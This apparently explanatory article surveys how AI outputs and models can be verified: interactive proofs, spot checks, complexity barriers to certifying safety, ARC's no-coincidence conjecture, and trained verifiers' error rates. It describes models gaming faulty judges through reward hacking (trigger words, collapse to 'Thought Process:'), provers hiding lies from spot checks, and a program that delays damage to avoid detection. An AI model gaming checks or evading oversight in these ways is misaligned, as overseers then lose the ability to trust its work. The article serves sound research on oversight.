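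A company that runs its own model can arrange this, and for a simple chatbot it may only mean resending the conversation without the later questions. A customer who reaches the model over the internet has to trust the company to do it. Hashing, by contrast, works even when the prover owns the computer, but it relies on assumptions about what the prover can't compute. Guan and colleagues doubt that it is wise to rely on such assumptions when overseeing AI. They cite the AI-discovered results against the Exponential Time Hypothesis, and a paper that assumes those results are correct and derives a faster-than-exponential attack on the discrete logarithm problem for elliptic curves, which underlies much of today's encryption.

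Rewinding can also reduce the prover's work. Guan and colleagues took Flock, a fast system for proving that a hash function was computed correctly, and replaced its cryptographic commitments with rewinding. The prover ran about twice as fast, partly because it needed a lower level of security. The original Flock aims for 128 bits because a prover could retry in private without limit. With rewinding, 40 bits are enough because the prover gets only one attempt at each run and the verifier sees it.

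### Testing the method on handwritten digits

Guan and colleagues also tested their protocol on the task from the first debate experiment. They trained the same kind of judge, which guesses a handwritten digit from six of its nonzero pixels. The computation gives the judge many random sets of six pixels from one image and outputs whether more than half of the judge's guesses favour a given digit. Each guess counts as one query to the oracle.

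The researchers used 50 images and from 256 to about 67 million (2⁸ to 2²⁶) questions per image. The median computation was about 30%-robust for every number of questions. The table gives medians for some of these numbers, with a chance of error below one in a trillion.

| Questions in the computation | Questions the verifier asked | Direct computation | Verifier's time, relative to direct | Prover's time, relative to direct |
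|---|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 76 | 0.064 microseconds | 6,976 times | 4,809 times |
| 65,536 | 76 | 14.9 microseconds | 46 times | 117 times |
| 4,194,304 | 76 | 0.95 milliseconds | 1.17 times | 61 times |
| 16,777,216 | 78 | 3.8 milliseconds | 0.39 times | 59 times |
| 67,108,864 | 80 | 15.5 milliseconds | 0.12 times | 59 times |

The number of questions barely changed while the computation grew by a factor of about 260,000. Checking became faster than direct computation at about seven million questions.

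That break-even point would come much earlier with a realistic oracle. The researchers had precomputed the judge's guesses, so a computer could look up each answer in about a quarter of a nanosecond. If a person needed 30 seconds per answer, 67 million answers would take about 64 years of nonstop work, while 80 would take 40 minutes. The prover's overhead would also be proportionally smaller, because it would spend most of its time obtaining answers.

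But the verifier doesn't need a prover for this task. It could show the judge about 80 random sets of pixels and take the digit the judge picks most often. The experiment measures how much work the protocol takes but gives no example of a task that needs it. Guan and colleagues point out that the protocol becomes useful when a computation processes the answers further or uses them to choose later questions. They chose only images that were at least 12.5%-robust in the smallest computation, 50 in all, so the results don't show how common robustness is. They also didn't count the work of saving and restoring the prover, though restoring a large model means copying its state each time.

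### Models that learn to prove their answers

In all these protocols, the honest prover follows a program that somebody wrote. A trained model would have to learn to give proofs. In *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness*, Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues (2024) trained *self-proving models*, which give an answer and then prove it to a fixed verifier. The verifier is written by hand and known to be sound, so its guarantee doesn't depend on how the model was trained.

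A user can infer little about a particular answer from a model's average accuracy. Amit and colleagues therefore separate two kinds of guarantee. *Soundness* means that the verifier accepts a wrong answer with probability at most s, for every question and every model, including a malicious one. *Verifiability* is the share of questions, drawn from some typical range, on which the verifier accepts the model's answer. A model with verifiability β is therefore correct on at least a share β − s of those questions.

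They tested the idea on greatest common divisors, the largest number that divides two given numbers. For 212 and 159, the answer is 53. The proof is the pair 1 and −1, because

$$1\times 212+(-1)\times 159=53.$$

The verifier checks this sum and confirms that 53 divides both numbers. Any common divisor of 212 and 159 also divides the sum, so none can be larger than 53. A model that answers 51 can't prove its answer, since 51 doesn't divide 212. The check takes two multiplications, an addition and two divisions.

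Amit and colleagues trained a small model with 6.3 million parameters on pairs of numbers up to 10,000, using two methods. In *transcript learning*, the model imitates proofs that the verifier accepted. In *reinforcement learning from verifier feedback*, the model writes its own proofs, and training reinforces those that the verifier accepts. The second method works only if the model already produces some valid proofs, so they started from a model that could prove some of its answers, though fewer than half.

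| Training | Correct answers | Answers with an accepted proof |
|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 99.8% | not applicable |
| Transcript learning | 98.8% | 60.3% |
| Transcript learning, then reinforcement learning | 98.9% | 78.3% |
| Transcript learning with intermediate steps | 98.6% | 96.0% |

After plain transcript learning, the model answered 38.5% of questions correctly but could not prove those answers, so a user who accepted only proven answers would have rejected them. Showing the model some intermediate steps of the standard method for finding the proof reduced this share to 2.6%. The models also proved answers for pairs that need more steps than the examples showed, so they had learned to do more than copy those steps. Reinforcement learning took over a month on one graphics processor, while a training run with intermediate steps took about 75 minutes.

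The experiment shows that a model can learn to produce proofs as well as answers, but finding greatest common divisors is easy for any computer. Each new task also needs its own proof system and, with these methods, its own model. In *Neural Interactive Proofs* (2024), the verifier is also a trained model, so nobody has to write one by hand, but the verifier's reliability then depends on its training. For a task that depends on human judgement, developers could in principle train a model to act as the prover in a protocol for robust computations, but the task would still have to be robust.

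### Which real tasks are robust?

Chen and colleagues argue that robustness is a natural requirement when people supply the answers, because people make mistakes and a conclusion that one changed answer would reverse isn't very meaningful. This is reasonable for surveys, average ratings and reviews of many studies. It is less convincing when the correct conclusion really does depend on one detail. For example, a misplaced comma can change what a contract means, even if every lawyer who reads it agrees that the comma is wrong.

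The examples that motivate this research often aren't robust. Chen and colleagues begin with an AI-written contract in which every passage must be correct, so a single false answer can reverse the verdict. Guan and colleagues describe a model that reads hundreds of pages of company records and reports which laws the company has broken. One email may establish a violation, so a prover may need only a few false answers about that email to change the verdict. Chen and colleagues leave open the question of which realistic tasks are robust.

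Even for a suitable task, the verifier has to know how robust the computation is on the input it is checking. A few wrong votes could reverse a 51 to 49 result but not a 90 to 10 result on the same question. In the debate protocol of Li and colleagues, a critic can object that a conclusion is too sensitive to errors, but a single prover has no critic. For a simple count, the verifier can build in a margin. To establish that more than 4,500 clauses are fair, it could require the prover to report at least 4,750. A prover would then have to lie about at least 250 clauses to get a false claim accepted, but an honest prover couldn't establish a true claim if fewer than 4,750 clauses were fair. For complicated computations, nobody may know how to set such a margin.

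Honest mistakes can also cause a verifier to reject a sound claim. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) notes that the classical theory assumes a verifier that carries out every check exactly. The protocols for robust computations reject a claim if even one sampled answer differs from the prover's. If an honest prover predicted the lawyer's answer correctly 99% of the time, it would fail at least one of 90 checks about 60% of the time. The verifier could instead check 300 clauses and allow up to seven mismatches. It would then have less than a 2% chance of rejecting the honest prover, and less than a 2% chance of accepting one that lies on 5% of the clauses. But the lawyer's work would increase from 45 minutes to two and a half hours.

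### What redundancy costs

Chen and colleagues suggest making tasks robust through redundancy, for example by rephrasing a question or asking several people and taking the majority answer. This protects against occasional human errors, but it doesn't by itself make spot checks work, because a prover can put all its lies in one place. Suppose 21 lawyers judge each of the 5,000 clauses, and every clause must be fair. A prover can hide an unfair clause by misreporting 11 of the 21 verdicts on it. The lies then make up about one in 9,500 of the 105,000 answers, compared with one in 5,000 when a single lawyer judges each clause, so the computation has become less robust.

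Such a lie would be easier to find only if the questions overlapped, so that one bad clause affected many answers. Fewer answers would then need checking, but a lawyer would have at least as much to read. For example, each question could ask whether every clause in a random half of the contract is fair. An unfair clause would make the true answer "no" about half the time, so seven such questions would have a 99% chance of exposing a prover that always answered "yes". But the lawyer would have to read 2,500 clauses to answer each question, or 17,500 in all, more than three times the length of the contract. With random groups of 50 clauses, the same confidence takes 459 questions and about 23,000 clause readings.

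Redundancy is more useful when it already exists in the facts being checked. If a company invents a large sale, its invoices, bank statements, delivery records and tax returns may all have to match the lie. A prover that vouches for the sale then has to misreport many records, and spot checks have a good chance of finding a false one.

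## Which claims about AI have no efficient check?

Spot checks, debates and interactive proofs all test a single piece of work, such as one contract. An overseer may also want a guarantee about the model itself, for example that it will never write an unfair clause, whatever anyone asks for. Checking one output involves only one input, but this guarantee has to cover every input the model could receive.

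Testing can't cover every prompt a model could receive. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens (word fragments) allows $10^{5000}$ different 1,000-token prompts. Testing a billion of them a second since the universe began would have covered fewer than $10^{27}$.

### One bad input refutes the claim

If the claim "no prompt of up to n bits makes this model produce something harmful" is false, one harmful prompt refutes it, since anyone can run the model on that prompt and look at the result. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) uses the same convention, under which a system is safe only if it behaves safely on every input.

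A harmful prompt is a short certificate that the model is unsafe, if someone can quickly recognise the output as harmful. The question of whether a harmful prompt exists is then in NP, and the claim that none exists is in coNP, like the claim that no suitable colouring exists for the numbers up to 7,825. Nobody knows a general way to write short proofs of such claims. If NP and coNP differ, as most theorists believe, then no proof system with an efficient verifier has short proofs of all the true ones.

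As with the colouring claim, an interactive proof could replace a long written one if "harmful" had an exact mathematical definition, but with the known general methods, the prover would have to do about as much work as searching through all the prompts. In a debate, a critic could defeat a false safety claim by naming one harmful prompt, but would have to find it first. Both methods lack an honest party able to do the work of producing the evidence.

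### Verifying a small network

Neural networks are a good test case because some of their properties have exact definitions. Many networks consist of ReLU units, which add up their weighted inputs and output the total if it is positive and 0 otherwise.

Katz and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, proved that finding an input that violates a simple property of a ReLU network is NP-complete. Translating a 3-SAT problem into a network shows why it is so hard. Each true-or-false variable becomes an input between 0 and 1. The condition "A is true, or B is false, or D is true" becomes the unit

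$$\max(0,\; b-a-d),$$

which outputs 1 if A is false, B is true and D is false, and 0 for the other seven assignments. To discourage fractions, the network also computes x − max(0, 2x − 1) for each input x, which is 0 when x is 0 or 1 and positive in between. The network's output is the sum of all these penalties, so it is 0 exactly when the input is an assignment that meets every condition. Anyone who could quickly decide whether the output always stays above 0 could quickly solve 3-SAT.

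Katz and colleagues tested their method on experimental networks for ACAS Xu, a system that helps unmanned aircraft avoid collisions. Each network had only 300 ReLU units, but every unit can be on or off, which gives about $2 \times 10^{90}$ combinations. Their program delayed setting units to on or off for as long as it could, and it handled networks about ten times as large as earlier methods could.

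Many newer tools calculate bounds and split the problem into cases only where the bounds are too loose. Suppose a network computes max(0, x) + max(0, −x) for x between −1 and 1, and someone claims that the output never exceeds 1.5. Each unit outputs at most 1, so adding the two maximums gives a bound of 2, which is too loose to prove the claim. If the tool treats positive and negative x separately, one unit is always 0 in each case, so the bound falls to 1. Checking two cases therefore proves the claim for infinitely many inputs. In a large network, though, the number of cases can double with every unit the tool has to split.

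Researchers compare these tools at an annual competition. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) report in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* that eight teams competed on 16 regular and 9 extended sets of problems. The 2026 round again compared the tools' speed and the size of problem they could handle (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*). A typical question is whether an image classifier gives the same answer when every pixel may change slightly. This is much narrower than whether a language model is safe, because it covers only inputs close to a known image and has an exact definition of failure.

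Verification has progressed much less for transformers, the type of network behind most language models. In *Transformers are Inherently Succinct*, Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin (2025) describe them as "largely out of reach". *Verification of Neural Networks (Lecture Notes)* (2026) also finds only a few works on verifying them, and those it lists study whether small changes to the input alter the output.

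Bergsträßer and colleagues studied the problem of deciding whether a given transformer, of a simplified kind, answers yes to at least one input of any length. They proved that this problem is EXPSPACE-complete, meaning that it is as hard as any problem solvable with an exponential amount of memory. A small transformer can check that its input lists the binary numbers from 0000 to 1111 in order by comparing each number with the one before, so the shortest input it accepts contains all 16 numbers. Bergsträßer and colleagues extended this idea to build transformers of size polynomial in n whose shortest accepted input has at least $2^{2^n}$ symbols, which is more than $10^{308}$ for n = 10.

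If "yes" meant a harmful answer, nobody could write down the input that proved such a transformer unsafe. The safety claim would no longer have a short refutation, so it wouldn't have the coNP form. Real language models accept only inputs of limited length, which restores the coNP form.

### Rice's theorem

AI systems also write programs, which may run for any length of time. Henry Rice proved in 1953 that if a property depends only on what a program does, and some programs have it while others don't, then no algorithm can decide for every program whether it has that property.

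The proof uses the halting problem. Suppose an algorithm could always determine whether a program will ever delete a file. For any program Q, we could write a new program that runs Q in isolation and deletes a file if and only if Q halts. Running the algorithm on the new program would then determine whether Q halts, which Turing proved no algorithm can do for every program.

*No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) gives an example that needs no knowledge of computability. A program goes through the even numbers from 4 upwards and takes a forbidden action if it finds one that isn't the sum of two primes. According to Goldbach's conjecture, an open problem, no such number exists. Nobody has found one below $4 \times 10^{18}$, so no ordinary test will catch the program doing anything wrong. But to certify it as safe, someone would have to prove the conjecture.

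If a program breaks a rule of the form "never do this", running it for long enough will reveal the violation, but no run without a violation proves that the program is safe, however long it lasts. Pérez-Acle shows that other rules are even harder to check. There is no general way to confirm even a violation of "every request eventually gets an answer", because a program that hasn't answered yet may just be slow.

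A time limit makes these questions decidable, since a checker can run the program until the limit. But Pérez-Acle proves that a checker that never errs must run for nearly the whole time limit on some programs. Real computers have finite memory, so Rice's theorem doesn't strictly apply to them. But a machine with m bits of memory has $2^m$ possible states, far too many to examine.

### Systems built to be checkable

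Rice's theorem rules out a checker that correctly sorts every program into safe or unsafe, but it allows one that rejects any program it can't show is safe, as Linux's eBPF verifier does. In *proof-carrying code*, the programmer supplies a proof of safety with the program, and the checker only has to check the proof. The Ethereum blockchain limits how much computation each transaction may use, so every program run on it must stop.

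Pérez-Acle's general condition is that a gatekeeper needs a checkable set that includes every program it must allow and none that it must refuse. The set can include or omit other safe programs. Pérez-Acle also advises rule writers to require something a program visibly does, such as publishing a signed statement before it acts, because a finite record can establish that it happened. But the record doesn't show that the program's later actions were harmless, so such a rule is easier to check partly because it requires less.

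An overseer can also skip certification and check each action as the system tries to take it. To block a forbidden operation, a monitor only has to recognise it, whatever the program might do on other inputs. This works well for operations with exact definitions, such as deleting a file. Harmful requests are harder to define, and *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2026) proves that, under cryptographic assumptions, for some language models no efficient filter can tell harmful prompts from harmless ones.

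### Does a trilemma rule out verified alignment?

In *On the Formal Limits of Alignment Verification*, Agarwal (2026) argues that no procedure for verifying an AI system's alignment can have all three of these properties:

- **Soundness.** Every system it certifies really is aligned.
- **Generality.** It certifies every aligned system, and the certificate covers all possible inputs.
- **Tractability.** It runs in time polynomial in the size of the system.

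*AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) cites this result to support its claim that alignment has no general solution. Agarwal gives three arguments, each of which starts from two of the properties and concludes that the third must fail. All three conclusions are logically equivalent to the statement that no procedure has all three properties, so one valid argument would be enough. The arguments rest on different assumptions, and only the one from computational complexity succeeds.

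A sound and general verifier would have to decide, for every network, whether any input violates the specification. It could therefore solve 3-SAT, so it can't run in polynomial time unless P = NP. Agarwal describes deciding whether every input meets the specification as NP-complete, but it is coNP-complete. The NP-complete problem is deciding whether any input violates it. This correction doesn't change the conclusion about running time, since a fast algorithm for either problem would solve both.

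Agarwal also argues that the question is undecidable for transformers. The argument requires either numbers of unlimited precision or an unlimited *chain of thought*, the text a model writes for itself before it answers. A model with fixed limits on both has only finitely many possible runs, so the question is decidable, though the search may still be impractically long.

Swapping two units in a layer, along with all their connections, changes a network's internal activity but not its outputs. Agarwal assumes that two networks with identical outputs on every input can still differ in alignment, so a verifier that treats them alike must be wrong about one of them. But Agarwal's theorem also assumes that alignment depends only on how a system maps inputs to outputs, which contradicts the first assumption.

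Most of Agarwal's evidence concerns systems that behave the same on their training data but differently elsewhere. For example, researchers trained agents to play CoinRun, a video game, on levels where the coin was always at the end. The agents learned to run to the end instead of to the coin. An overseer can expose this by moving the coin, so the example doesn't show that systems can differ in alignment while behaving identically everywhere.

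Tests alone cannot show that a system behaves well on every input. A fast verifier can test only finitely many inputs, and another system could give the same outputs on all of those and misbehave on the rest. But a verifier that reads the network's weights can prove a claim about infinitely many inputs in a few steps, as in the example with two ReLU units. Agarwal's own opening example is a sorting procedure that provably sorts every list.

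If P ≠ NP, no fast procedure can correctly decide, for every network and without a prover's help, whether the network meets an exact specification. The difficulty comes mostly from requiring a correct answer for every network. A company only has to certify its own model, and it can design and train that model to be easier to verify.

Agarwal agrees that relaxing any one property makes verification possible, and suggests restricting the range of inputs. That restriction alone doesn't make verification fast, because the network built from a 3-SAT problem is hard to verify even though its inputs all lie between 0 and 1. Agarwal's example of fast verification also fixes the size of the network, which makes a polynomial time limit mean very little. It is more useful to let the verifier reject some good networks. Calculating bounds without splitting into cases is sound and fast, and it covers every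 input in the chosen range, but it would have rejected the true claim about the two ReLU units.

### How much communication does alignment take?

Nayebi (2025), in *Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment*, studies how many messages people and AI systems must exchange before they agree about what they want. In the model, N participants estimate the value of M objectives, one for each task. They succeed if, with probability above 1 − δ, their estimates for each objective differ by at most ε. If each task has at most D possible states, the number of messages they need is at most proportional to

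$$MN^2D+\frac{M^3N^7}{\varepsilon^2\delta^2}.$$

For one person, one AI system and one objective, this is roughly $D + 1/(\varepsilon^2\delta^2)$. The problem is D, the number of states, which doubles with every yes-or-no fact needed to describe the task. Twenty facts give about a million states, and 100 give about $10^{30}$.

That formula is an upper limit, so it doesn't show that agreement must take that long. Nayebi's lower bounds concern the number of tasks and participants. If either is exponentially large, no protocol can avoid exponential overhead, even when all participants are fully rational and have unlimited computing power.

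These results depend on Nayebi letting the participants start from different priors, the probabilities they assign before exchanging any messages. Scott Aaronson showed earlier that two participants who share a prior need only about $1/(\delta\varepsilon^2)$ messages, however many states there are. With ε and δ both 0.1, this is about 1,000, ignoring constant factors. The lower bounds also matter only if there are exponentially many objectives to settle separately. Many human aims overlap, so a few general principles might cover many tasks. Nayebi also discusses conditions under which alignment becomes more feasible.

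The bounds are on the number of messages exchanged, not on the time it takes to check finished work. They matter for certification because checking that no input leads to harm requires a definition of "harmful", and people may need a long exchange to produce one.

### Hard cases and ordinary ones

NP-completeness and Rice's theorem concern a checker's worst case. To see how often hard cases arise by chance, Pérez-Acle tested 2.2 million random programs of 4 to 24 instructions. About 1.6% of them ever performed a forbidden operation. Running each program for eight steps missed 30.2% of the longest unsafe ones, while running it for 32 steps missed 0.2%. Across the whole sample, 64 steps missed two unsafe programs and 128 steps missed none.

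Pérez-Acle concludes that the obstruction is "adversarial rather than typical". But random instructions are a poor model of the programs an overseer would worry about. A program that waits until a certain date before doing damage would pass any short test, and a capable system could easily write one to avoid detection.

Trained networks lie between random programs and deliberately deceptive ones. Nobody designs them to encode hard 3-SAT problems or to be easy to verify, and training might reward behaviour that conceals a fault. The worst-case theorems don't show how hard such networks are to check.

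### The no-coincidence conjecture

In *A computational no-coincidence principle*, the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit research group, proposes a conjecture about cases that are neither easy nor deliberately hard. The paper starts from the mathematician Timothy Gowers's idea that an apparently outrageous coincidence in mathematics always has a reason. If 11% of the digits of π were 3s, instead of the expected 10%, mathematicians would look for an explanation, even if they couldn't find a proof.

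The formal version concerns *reversible circuits*, which never give the same output for two different inputs. Let C be such a circuit with 3n input bits and 3n output bits. C has property P if no input ending in n zeros produces an output ending in n zeros. One bad input would refute the claim that C has property P, just as one would refute "no input causes harm".

For a circuit that behaved randomly, the property would be an extraordinary coincidence. If n is 10, about a million inputs end in ten zeros, and each has a 1 in 1,024 chance of producing an output that also ends in ten zeros. We would expect about 1,024 inputs to violate the property, and the chance that none do is about one in $10^{445}$. But a circuit that flips every bit obviously has the property, because the zeros at the end all become ones.

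The conjecture is that there is a polynomial-time verifier V, which receives a circuit C and an advice string π, such that:

- for every C with property P, some π of length polynomial in the size of C makes V accept
- for 99% of random reversible circuits, no π makes V accept.

The advice would describe the structure that explains why the circuit has no bad inputs. Given suitable advice, V must accept every circuit with no bad inputs, but it only has to reject most random circuits, whatever the advice. If V had to reject every circuit that has a bad input, the conjecture would be equivalent to NP = coNP, which most theorists think is false.

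This weaker soundness means that V can accept false claims. ARC gives the example of a circuit that leaves its first n bits unchanged and scrambles the rest with no visible pattern. Such a circuit has about a 37% chance of having the property. V must accept all the circuits that have it, and if nothing else distinguishes them, it will also accept many that don't. A dishonest prover could choose a circuit of this kind with a bad input. The advice is therefore evidence that a claim is plausible, but not a certificate that holds against a dishonest prover.

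The conjecture is still open. ARC suspects that, even if it is true, mathematicians can't prove it from their standard axioms, because they can't rule out that some circuit has the property by chance. With an additional assumption, the conjecture implies stronger versions of itself, according to *amplifying the computational no coincidence conjecture* (2025), a post on the Alignment Forum.

In *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture*, Dunbar and Aaronson (2025) write that if the conjecture is true and someone finds an accurate verifier, that would be evidence that rare behaviour leaves detectable structure inside a network. They add that if the conjecture is false, circuits that nobody can explain may be common, and AI models may contain them.

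Dunbar and Aaronson also propose a version for random neural networks and say they are "agnostic" about whether it is true. They replace P with the property that none of the $2^n$ inputs makes all n outputs negative. As stated, this property isn't rare. Each input has a $1/2^n$ chance of making every output negative, so a network has one such input on average. If a network's responses to different inputs were independent, about 37% of networks would have none. V would have to accept all of these, but the conjecture allows it to accept only 1% of random networks. If inputs counted as bad when only half of the outputs were negative, bad inputs would be common and networks without them would be rare, as the original idea requires.

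The practical aim of the Alignment Research Center (ARC) is to estimate from a model's weights how often the model will fail catastrophically, even if no test has ever produced such a failure. In *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, an ARC researcher writes that the group doesn't yet fully understand a single non-trivial example of how to identify structure and use it in such an estimate.

Deliberately disguising a model's weights could also make them hard to check. Most cryptographers believe that any program can be rewritten so that no efficient observer can learn more from the code than from its inputs and outputs. If someone scrambled a model's weights this way, analysing the finished network would be hopeless in the worst case. ARC therefore plans to watch the network during training and record each piece of structure as it forms, but an overseer who receives only the finished weights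 wouldn't have that record.

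## How well do trained models check other models' work?

Nobody can yet certify how a large language model will behave on every input, so developers check its outputs one at a time, often with a second trained model. The second model can check thousands of answers an hour, including work that has no exact specification, such as an essay or a contract clause. But no theorem limits how often it accepts a wrong answer. Its soundness is an error rate measured on a particular set of answers, and the rate may be quite different on others.

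### When wrong answers outnumber right ones

Suppose a model writes 1,000 candidate answers to a hard problem and only one is correct. A verifier accepts 95% of correct answers and 1% of wrong ones, which sounds reliable. On average it accepts 0.95 correct answers and about ten of the 999 wrong ones, so an accepted answer is right only about 9% of the time. In general, if a share p of the candidates is correct and the verifier accepts correct answers with probability a and wrong ones with probability b, the share of accepted answers that are right is about

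$$\frac{pa}{pa+(1-p)b}.$$

When half the candidates are correct, 99% of the answers the same verifier accepts are correct. That share falls to 91% when a tenth of the candidates are correct and 49% when a hundredth are. For the problem with one correct answer in 1,000, accepting every correct answer instead of 95% of them would hardly help. For 90% of accepted answers to be correct, the verifier would have to accept only about one in every 9,500 wrong answers.

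A sound verifier doesn't have this problem. Whatever it accepts is right, even if it had to reject a billion candidates first.

Some verifiers score each answer, and the developer keeps the one with the highest score. *Proof-Carrying Cognition* (2026) simulates this for scores with a correlation of 0.5 to true quality. Picking the highest-scoring of 4,096 answers gave 50.2% of the improvement that a perfect verifier would have given.

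### How often trained verifiers err

*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) surveys 58 studies of the errors that automatic checkers make. The table gives some of the rates from the survey, which come from work by Cai, El Mansouri, Mahmoud and their colleagues. MATH-500 is a set of 500 competition problems, and a rubric is a list of criteria for marking an answer. The last column applies the formula above to a case where one item in ten is good.

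| Checker | Wrong items accepted | Correct items rejected | Accepted items that are right, if one in ten is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written rules, MATH-500 | 0% | 10.4% | 100% |
| Language model, MATH-500 | 33.6% | 16.2% | 22% |
| Reward model trained for mathematics, answers with planted errors | 2.0% | 39.2% | 77% |
| Weak model judge, medical rubrics | 10.3% | 6.8% | 50% |
| Weak model judge, science rubrics | 19.8% | 4.4% | 35% |

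The reward model rejects nearly two in five correct answers, but it is far better than the language model at picking out a rare correct answer because it seldom accepts a wrong one. The hand-written rules mostly fail by rejecting correct answers in an unexpected format, such as 0.5 instead of 1/2.

These rates also depend on which model wrote the answers and how hard the problems are. In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) had 15 language models solve about 4,400 problems and then judge each other's solutions without an answer key. The verifiers recognised correct solutions more reliably on easy problems, and they caught weak models' mistakes more often than strong models' mistakes. According to Gupta and Joshi, the share of wrong answers that one verifier rejected fell from 68% to 17% as the models writing them got stronger. It also rejected 49% of the correct answers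 to the hardest quarter of the problems, compared with 0.6% for the easiest quarter.

Checking can help weak models more than strong ones, because weak models make more obvious mistakes. With OpenAI's GPT-4o as the verifier, a 9-billion-parameter model nearly matched a 27-billion-parameter model from the same family. But overseers most need to check strong models.

### Training against the verifier

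Developers also use verifiers to train models. In *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards*, the model writes several answers to each question, the verifier's output determines which are rewarded, and training makes answers like the rewarded ones more likely. If a correct answer earns a reward of 1 with probability a and a wrong one with probability b, correct answers earn a − b more on average. For the verifier that accepts 95% of correct answers and 1% of wrong ones, this difference is 0.94, close to the 1 that a perfect verifier would give. In the selection example, 91% of the answers this verifier accepted were wrong, but it may still work well for training, because training averages over many answers and random errors tend to cancel.

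Rad and colleagues, whose analysis Gupta and Joshi describe, predict that when errors are random, a model learns at a rate proportional to a − b, so it learns nothing if the difference is zero and gets worse if it is negative. In an experiment by Lv and colleagues, a small Qwen model improved from 5% to 72% on MATH-500 with the rewards for 40% of the questions reversed, compared with 76% with correct rewards. A Llama model of similar size failed to learn when only 30% were reversed, so the formula isn't a safe guide for every model.

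A checker's errors are much more dangerous when a model can learn to cause them. Egashira and colleagues trained models on arithmetic with a checker that also rewarded wrong answers containing a particular word or phrase. When the word was "python", accuracy fell to 0.6%, compared with 85.6% under a correct checker. When it was "Certainly" at the start of the answer, accuracy stopped rising at 64.3%. A phrase that earned the reward only half the time didn't have this effect, because the model gained too little by using it.

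Real model judges have weaknesses of this kind. Zhao and colleagues found that some approved a response consisting only of a colon, or of a phrase that usually opens a solution. Llama-3-70B accepted such responses 80.6% of the time on average, and GPT-4o 14.6%. When they trained a model against a vulnerable judge, 94% of the model's outputs became the words "Thought Process:".

A test on ordinary answers might never have revealed that weakness, because ordinary answers contain more than two words. A measured error rate is an average over the answers in the test, but training moves the model towards answers that the verifier rates too highly. If a verifier is sound in the mathematical sense, no such answers exist.

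Developers can retrain a judge on the tricks they discover. Li, Wu and Liu did this and prevented all eight of the collapses they had seen in earlier runs, but a new search still found phrases that got wrong answers past the retrained judges between 9% and 31% of the time. Egashira and colleagues replaced the faulty checker with a correct one at regular intervals. Using the correct checker on one training step in ten turned a permanent plateau into a delay, but preventing a collapse required using it on every second step, which would save only half of the human work if the correct checker were a person.

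### The generation-verification gap

If a model recognises correct answers better than it produces them, it can improve by filtering its own work. *Mind the Gap* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) measures this advantage as the *generation-verification gap*, which is the accuracy of the answers that remain after filtering minus the accuracy of all the answers. Suppose a model is right 40% of the time and, when checking its work, accepts 90% of its correct answers and 30% of its wrong ones. About 67% of the accepted answers are then right, so the gap is 27 percentage points.

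Song and colleagues sampled 128 answers to each question from models in the Qwen, Llama and Yi families, and had models score the answers. On school and competition mathematics, the gap was zero or negative for the smallest models. For larger models, with a suitable way of asking for the score, the gap divided by the room left for improvement grew steadily with the computing power used in training. The gap also grew when a stronger model did the checking, and shrank when a stronger model wrote the answers.

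The Sudoku results suggest that complexity theory is not a reliable guide to the gap between a model's ability to solve problems and its ability to check answers. Solving large Sudoku grids is NP-hard and checking them is easy, but when the models had to solve and check 4 × 4 puzzles, only the largest gained anything from checking. Qwen-2 with 72 billion parameters went from about 9% correct to 26%, while the version with 7 billion stayed at 2%. A few lines of code could have checked every grid perfectly, but a given model may not have learned to carry out that check.

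A model also can't keep improving by training on its own judgement. After two or three rounds of filtering and retraining, the gap had almost disappeared, partly because the model had settled on wrong answers to some questions. Gupta and Joshi describe another training run, in which a model treated its own most common answer as correct. Within about 260 steps, the share of accurate rewards fell from 80% to 48%, while the average reward kept rising.

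On trivia questions, Song and colleagues found gaps of less than one point and suggested that a model either knows a fact or doesn't. *The Future of Facts* (Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre, 2026) disagrees. It reports training eight open models on invented facts, such as the cure for a made-up disease, and testing them after every pass through the data. The models could tell whether a proposed answer was right before they could produce it themselves, and they kept the ability to check answers longer when training moved on to other subjects. OpenAI's GPT 5.4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash showed a similar pattern with share prices and basketball scores. They could neither recall nor recognise the answer for events with little coverage, could only recognise it for events with more, and could do both for events with the most.

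The two groups disagree partly because they tested models on different kinds of wrong answers. Davidson and colleagues used wrong answers from other sources, whereas Song and colleagues used each model's own mistakes, which it may already find plausible. Davidson and colleagues also retrained models on a changed fact. The models then produced only the new answer, but when judging answers they accepted both the old and the new as correct. An overseer who used such a model to check a report could miss outdated statements.

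### Combining weak verifiers

Several unreliable verifiers may be better than one. In the 1,000-candidate example, if two verifiers each accept 95% of correct answers and 1% of wrong ones, and their errors are independent, an answer that both accept is right about 90% of the time, compared with 9% with one verifier.

In *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers*, Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues (2025) combined 33 judges and reward models in a system called Weaver, which gives more weight to the accurate ones. Weaver has few known answers to test them against, so it estimates their accuracy from how often they agree. For example, two judges that are each right 90% of the time and err independently will agree on 82% of yes-or-no questions, since both are right on 81% and both wrong on 1%. Someone who sees only the 82% can calculate the 90%, provided the judges are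 equally accurate and better than chance.

The researchers had Llama 3.3 70B write 100 answers to each question and used different methods to choose one.

| Method of choosing | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | Average over four tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| The first answer | 78.0% | 42.9% | 68.4% |
| The most common answer | 83.0% | 47.4% | 72.2% |
| Weaver | 93.4% | 72.1% | 87.7% |
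| A perfect verifier | 98.6% | 81.0% | 91.9% |

Saad-Falcon and colleagues use "generation-verification gap" to mean the difference between the score in the last row and the score of the method in use, which is 4.2 points for Weaver. A large gap in their sense means that the verifier is failing, while Song and colleagues use the term so that a large gap means the verifier is helping.

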